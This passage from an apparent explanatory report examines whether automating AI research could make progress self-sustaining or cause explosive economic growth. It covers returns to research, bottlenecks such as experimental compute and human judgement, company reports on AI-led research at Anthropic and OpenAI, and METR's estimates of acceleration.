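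The paper then estimates how much AI has contributed. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

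The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, and labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2–4% per point over the same range. The Anthropic engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong range for calculating the gain per point.

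Another estimate of the same number also suggests that AI is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from older data that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers of the same quality. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if the figure is 30%, and the whole budget if it is 15%. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

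The estimate is more sensitive to the return to research. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list several besides the one they used. Putting each one into the formula and leaving everything else unchanged gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
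| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold, but the gains implied by METR's survey are still below it. AI has therefore probably not reached self-sustaining acceleration, though the margin is too uncertain to be very reassuring.

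The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful. If the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by only a quarter, the last 8 must account for the rest of the fourfold gain, or about 15% per point, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. They mention OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

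A single jump in productivity speeds up research once. The acceleration sustains itself only if the resulting improvements lead to a further jump that is at least as large in proportion. The rough doubling in the pace of development that METR staff reported at Anthropic could happen whether or not that threshold is met, so it does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

### Could better software be enough?

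In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discussed whether automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. This is the fastest scenario for automated research, because nobody would have to build factories or power stations first. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as researchers have tested it.

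The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, a return to research above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. With a return of 1.2, doubling the research effort leads to 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which more than doubles the effort again. With a return of 0.8, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

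The returns in the table above range from 0.37 to 2.1, so past progress does not show which of these would happen. The condition is stricter if research also needs compute-heavy experiments. If half of research effort depends on a fixed supply of experimental compute, doubling efficiency raises total effort by only about 41%, so the return would have to be above 2. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is therefore about whether AI researchers could learn more from each experiment.

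In 2025, forecasters who considered a large acceleration thought it was possible but unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without a large acceleration, because the successor could be only slightly better and take just as long to build.

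### From AI research to the whole economy

Explosive economic growth requires more than better algorithms. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation could make a whole economy's growth accelerate or even explode. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes much the same loop as Alexander does, in which ideas raise output, more output allows more AI systems to be built, and those systems produce more ideas.

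In ordinary growth models, investment alone does not produce explosive growth, because machines need workers. If capital has an elasticity of one-third, a common textbook figure, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by only about 26%. But if machines can do everything workers do, twice as many machines can produce twice as much. Part of that output can pay for more machines, with no shortage of labour to slow the process.

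Suppose machines have replaced all the workers in an economy, so that output grows as fast as capital. If the economy has capital worth three years of output, invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, both grow by about 3% a year. Better technology that doubled what each machine produced would raise growth to about 12%, and a fourfold improvement would raise it to about 28%, close to the usual definition of explosive growth. Replacing workers would not be enough without better technology, but automated research could supply that technology and continue to improve it.

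Open Philanthropy published this argument as a case for taking explosive growth seriously. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and he considered stagnation highly plausible too. Most economists expected neither outcome. In a survey of long-run forecasts that he reviewed, the mean estimate for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought the average was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%.

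That survey is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. The experts rated their own expertise in the subject at only 6 out of 10. They were shown growth rates for the 20th century but not the longer record, and were not asked about advanced AI or about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. Still, the survey shows that few of them saw explosive growth as a natural continuation of the past, so the case for such growth has to depend on what AI will be able to do.

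Income from AI could also strengthen the loop inside AI companies well before it affects the whole economy. More capable models bring in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening. In their larger model, the contributions of the separate loops add up. If the research loop supplied 0.7 of the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating and the economic loops supplied 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough, though neither would be enough alone. The economic loops would be slower, because a company must first sell its products and then buy and install new chips.

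The acceleration might also stay within AI research. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that the ability that improves itself need not be the one people care about. Programming ability might explode, but the ability to do science would rise with it only if the two were closely linked. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, while many useful jobs have no such test.

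If the acceleration were narrow, the forecasters would be right about automated research but could still be wrong about economic growth. AI might solve famous problems in mathematics while most businesses changed slowly. Faster economic growth could follow later if narrow research produced a method that let AI learn unfamiliar work from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider that possible, but their condition for accelerating algorithms does not imply that it will happen.

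## What could stop automated research from compounding?

Some critics accept that AI could do research but deny that an explosion would follow. Their main argument is that research has many steps, and the slowest ones limit the whole process. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work instantly. The other steps still take 10 days, so the project goes ten times faster, and no improvement to the automated steps can speed it up further.

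A tenfold gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once. The project can speed up further only if AI takes over some of the remaining 10 days' work. If AI takes over five of those days, the project goes twenty times faster than it did originally. For a hundredfold gain, AI would have to do 99 of the original 100 days' work.

The gains from faster AI shrink well before they reach the limit. If AI does the 90 days of work at ten times human speed, the project takes 19 days. Making the AI ten times faster again cuts that only to about 11 days. Self-sustaining acceleration is hard to achieve when AI cannot do the steps that take most of the time.

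### Can researchers work around the slow steps?

The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs the same 10 days of human work. A team with unlimited AI help might work differently, for example by having AI test a thousand ideas and a person judge only the best few. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

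Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a limit for AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is below 1, the most that unlimited AI labour can speed up research is

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The formula assumes that human researchers move to the tasks AI cannot do. The table shows the limit for three values of σ, including 0.61, which Tadepalli uses for AI research.

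| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 720 times | About 134,000 times |

Two people who agree that AI can do 90% of research could therefore differ almost fortyfold in their estimates of the maximum speedup. If σ is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit.

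### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, who proposed the 1995 model of research, now applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the tasks that limit output "weak links". The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The article also quotes Jones's favourite example from computing. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

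Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some kinds of work in infinite amounts. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The calculation uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, which means that more of one kind of work is a poor substitute for another. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by only about 1%. Infinite cognitive work, counted as a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. The second result depends heavily on σ, since GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75. The calculation also holds all other work fixed, so it leaves out anything that displaced office workers might produce in other jobs.

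Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They calibrate it in two ways, with machines everywhere improving either at the average pace of American business since 1950 or at the much faster pace of the computer industry.

| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a given task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
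| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Approaches 19% very slowly | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady growth. The faster scenario includes explosive growth, but decades after the dates in *AI 2027*. Newer figures in the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raise the highest growth rate marked for the faster scenario from 9.6% to 13%.

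These estimates rest on a shaky measurement, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". To measure how much work machines had taken over since 1950, they had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lead of machines over people in American business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

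The larger uncertainty is whether past automation is a good guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak, places the 13% in 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects earlier automation. Even the faster scenario assumes that machines improve no faster than computers have. If AI learns to do most office work within a few years, the weak-link argument would still apply, but the economy would reach its remaining weak links much sooner than in either simulation.

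### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

Automated AI researchers would need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. Better software can increase the number of researchers without adding chips, so experimental compute could become the bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute.

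They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company increases its compute per employee in response to such a change, the higher its σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

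The same purchases can give very different values of σ, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose the price of computing falls to a quarter while pay stays the same, and a company responds by buying 32 times as much compute per employee. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2.5, because 4 to the power of 2.5 is 32. But if the company's largest models also need 32 times as much compute, it can run only as many full-sized experiments per employee as before. Each one now costs eight times as much, yet the company has not replaced any experiments with people, so σ is zero. The two estimates therefore differ mainly over whether a useful experiment has to grow with the model.

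If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that better software alone causes an explosion only if each idea makes later ones so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused one without AI. They consider that condition implausible.

The data cannot settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate in particular, because under that assumption the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

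The research group Epoch AI has argued that researchers and experiments are probably complements, as many pairs of inputs are elsewhere in the economy. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, quotes Epoch as conceding that it knew of no good estimate of this for AI research. Those who think an explosion is possible reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, so it matters less whether they are complements. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to test each idea on the largest model the company can train, because that will always take most of its chips.

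Another reply is that σ cannot be constant over very large changes. If a low σ held everywhere, a laboratory that did its calculations on an abacus could make its researchers only a few times more productive by switching to a modern data centre. That is plainly wrong, so a low σ estimated from small changes may also give the wrong limit for millions of AI researchers. But the example does not show how high the true limit is.

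Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful about an explosion. They take the intermediate case, where σ is 1, and attribute about two-thirds of research effort to compute. Doubling the number of researchers then raises total effort by only 26%, which cuts the return to research to about a third. Their growth figures imply a return of about 1 before this correction and about a third after it, far below the 1 that an explosion requires. Even a return of 2.1, which follows from the most optimistic estimate of algorithmic progress, would fall to 0.7.

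They propose settling the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Data, larger models and human judgement

Better algorithms may not be the main source of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most supposed algorithmic progress has come from better data. The gain from filtering bad text out of training data comes only once, but developers can keep making new exercises for models to practise on, and AI may be able to help. If it can, the need for better data would slow progress without stopping it.

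There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough training compute to exploit it. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would then run out of useful improvements. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. Researchers who could not get more chips might look for improvements that don't require them.

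Human judgement could be harder to replace than any of these inputs. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If people keep that role, they will have to evaluate a rapidly growing number of results. Whether AI can learn to choose good problems is an empirical question, and its weakness at this today is poor evidence that it can't learn.

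Outside AI research, many experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a drug takes ten years to develop and trials take up nine of those years, designing it instantly saves only one year. AI could help more by choosing drugs less likely to fail, or by designing trials that answer several questions at once. Scientists can also run many trials in parallel if they have the money and the patients. But when they need one result to decide what to test next, they still have to wait for it, however intelligent the AI is.

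### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research accelerates, the gains may stay within what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities and add little to the broad ones that raise economic output. Training AI to make programs run faster may do little to help it negotiate or manage a hospital, tasks where success is harder to measure and good data are scarce.

Faster algorithmic progress accelerates broad abilities only if each gain in efficiency continues to improve them enough. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, the second 9 and the third a little under 7, AI research is accelerating. But if those doublings raise broad ability by 10%, 5% and 2.5%, broad progress slows from 10% a year to about 4%. Rapid progress on AI research benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that economic growth will follow, unless the research also finds a better way for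 models to learn unfamiliar work.

Gains in one part of AI research can also fail to spread to the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training will still use half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, like the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues expect, unless AI became able to improve the other process too.

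### A lasting limit or a delay?

A bottleneck would make AI an ordinary technology only if it lasted. Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens if machines can never do the final 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at the work left to them. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slower of their scenarios, the two outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so economic statistics could not show during that time whether the bottleneck was permanent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments, also treats explosive growth as possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

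Even a permanent weak link does not rule out a burst of very fast growth. With σ at 0.3, infinite automation of 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. Over 50 years, that would add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, but if it took only five, output would grow by about 29% a year, close to the usual definition of explosive growth, before slowing.

Progress can also keep accelerating while people still do some of the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, using a model in which some tasks always need people. An explosion still occurs in that model if AI takes over human tasks fast enough and the amount of research each chip can do also grows fast enough. If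 AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work with no extra AI researchers.

Tadepalli estimates one return for taking over tasks and another for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The first is about 3.5, based on the growth of METR's time horizons, and the second is 1.07. Both could plausibly be below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out limits on experimental compute, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion in the real world. The results do suggest that the human steps in AI research may be a weaker obstacle than the supply of automated researchers.

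A shortage of experimental compute would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but companies can build more chips. Progress could then still accelerate, though only as fast as companies can build factories and power stations. Experiments that take years would delay AI's effects on medicine and industry but would not make them small. AI forecasts would be an ordinary case of the extrapolation error if, instead, people will always have to do some essential tasks that have no substitute, or if progress stays narrow.

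Jones expects a long delay, but says the eventual effects would not be small even if they took 30 years instead of five. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

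## How much research does AI automate so far?

By late 2026, AI agents were doing much of the daily work of research at the leading AI companies, though people still chose the problems and judged the results. These agents are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best data but also sell the models. Outside researchers have run far fewer tests, often on older models.

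### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, and means that AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

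Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated them each month, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to the website Globaia, the share that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August.

Anthropic had its own models produce these ratings, then compared them with ratings by staff. The two agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so human judgement is not a firm standard either. An error of one level can move a task from AL3 to AL4, which adds it to the share that Claude leads. Such errors could easily make the 26% too high or too low. They are less likely to explain the rise from 1%, since they would have had to inflate the ratings more each month.

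In the same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks set by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents therefore supplied about three-quarters of the total hours, but an agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's. A researcher might set four agents to work on one problem and throw away three of the results. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

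OpenAI also used AI to classify whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably more common in open-ended research than in fixing a bug.

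The agents took over one kind of help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams had held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

### Can AI carry out a research project alone?

AI agents already do very well when a computer can score their work. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. On these tasks, an agent can try something, check the score and try again. Open-ended research has no such score, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

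*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder kind of work. It gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a certain kind of model receives data that no longer resemble the data it learned from. The papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

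Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. The researchers had to repair one software fault, and they extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

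The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors first tried, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful ones existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for using the model, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

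The graders knew AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing tool found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment.

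If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, developers might use its reviews to train AI systems to do better research. The experiment cannot show whether that would work, because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so the result fits a view they already held, though researchers from the UK AI Security Institute took part too. The team asked twelve collaborators for predictions in advance, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering: nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

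Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, and saw nearly all the same failures. A stronger model or better software around it might still have done better. They plan to test newer models.

It is unclear whether AI companies need research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions and how much comes from steadily improving a measurable score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still automate much of the work that improves models. OpenAI claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page technical document it published with the models does not mention this.

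### Results in mathematics and other sciences

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Even a valid Lean proof shows only that a theorem is true as written, so mathematicians still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted and whether it matters.

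Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be hard to tell who discovered what. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have sped up the last part of a human project, which would be useful but a much smaller achievement than making the discovery independently.

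AI is improving quickly at the computer work involved in science. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 24.7%. The gap is far larger than the reported margin of error, but the figures come from the company that sells both models. Like the tests that agents pass in AI research, this test also consists of tasks that someone has already chosen and defined.

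### Why more automated work need not mean faster research

The share of research work that AI does is not the same as how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

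Anthropic has also reported shipping about eight times as much code as before, though The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the company's bottleneck.

An online discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR includes a simple model for interpreting the eightfold figure. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding took no time, they could finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase would then mean that most of the extra code went into things that were not worth writing before. Alternatively, more code may partly replace the other work, for example by letting researchers test ideas they would otherwise have had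 to think through. Another participant described testing many more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

OpenAI's figures are similarly hard to interpret. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

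### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

A controlled trial gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on large software projects they knew well. Each programmer listed real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

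The slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better. METR gathered newer data, mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and thought AI was probably helping programmers more by then. But it could no longer run a clean comparison, because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI. The finding that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down is still relevant, because companies often measure the benefits of AI by asking their staff.

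METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

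By October, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes mostly from informal polls on Slack. METR considered it very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

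### Has progress sped up?

Measuring how quickly models improve is a way to estimate automation without relying on people's own reports. In September 2026 Ramez Naam argued that automation at AI companies had risen steeply but the rate of progress had not. He reasoned that if agents were doing so much more of the research, capabilities should have started to improve faster, and he could not see that in the data. Benjamin Todd had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion earlier that year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

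Anthropic's assessment that month was close to Naam's. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. It did report some acceleration, which Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives as at least 1.5 times.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence against Naam. METR could see the scores of models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before October 2025, and about 29 a year afterwards. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the trend had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The effects of research done with AI's help in the summer of 2026 would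 show up in unreleased models first, so Naam may have looked too early.

The table compares the main estimates for Anthropic.

| What the estimate covers | Multiple of the earlier level or rate |
|---|---|
| Productivity, as reported by staff | About 12 |
| Amount of code shipped | About 8 |
| METR's overall judgement of the pace of progress | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Growth in benchmark scores, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
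| Growth in benchmark scores, with other companies' models added | 1.4 |

The estimates are much smaller for the improvement in the models than for the work people do. METR gives two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, part of its rapid progress since then was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

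METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. From that guess, the AI Futures Project calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate is compatible with the finding in the Opus 5.5 system card. People could still disagree about what counts as a dramatic change. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

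Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index behind the doubling consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed with one another about some of this. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models.

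In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

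The evidence also covers only one company. The best score on Epoch's public index had reached 174 by November, which Globaia describes as a jump, but one new model cannot show whether the whole field has sped up. Globaia also notes that METR's data fit two explanations: Anthropic's progress jumped once, or it has entered a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. METR's report therefore does not show which is right.

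### Assistants or replacements?

METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

Epoch's map of AI research divides the work of researchers and engineers into 62 tasks and estimates how much of each one AI typically does. AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching experiments. People still decide what to work on, how to divide computing power and what to release, with AI only helping them think. Epoch calls these estimates best guesses, but they fit the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could run almost any experiment but were poor at choosing which to run.

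AI assistance has therefore sped up research considerably at one company, which weakens the claim that AI is like any other tool that keeps progress steady. It has not yet removed the need for human researchers. To do that, AI would have to get better at choosing problems and recognising when an approach has failed.

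## Is AI spreading through the economy like earlier technologies?

AI has sped up work at a few companies that build it, but most of the economy consists of hospitals, shops, factories and offices that still have to work out how to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, even if AI itself improves extremely quickly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a laboratory breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view.

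They still expect large effects, and think most jobs could eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They compare this change to factory workers' shift to supervising machines. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities. That makes the view hard to score, because someone who gives a sudden transformation a 5% chance and someone who gives it 40% could both accept the same median.

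### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products (which they call innovation), and people or firms adopt those products. The last stage is diffusion, in which use spreads through society, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own example, measure and limits on speed.

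| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
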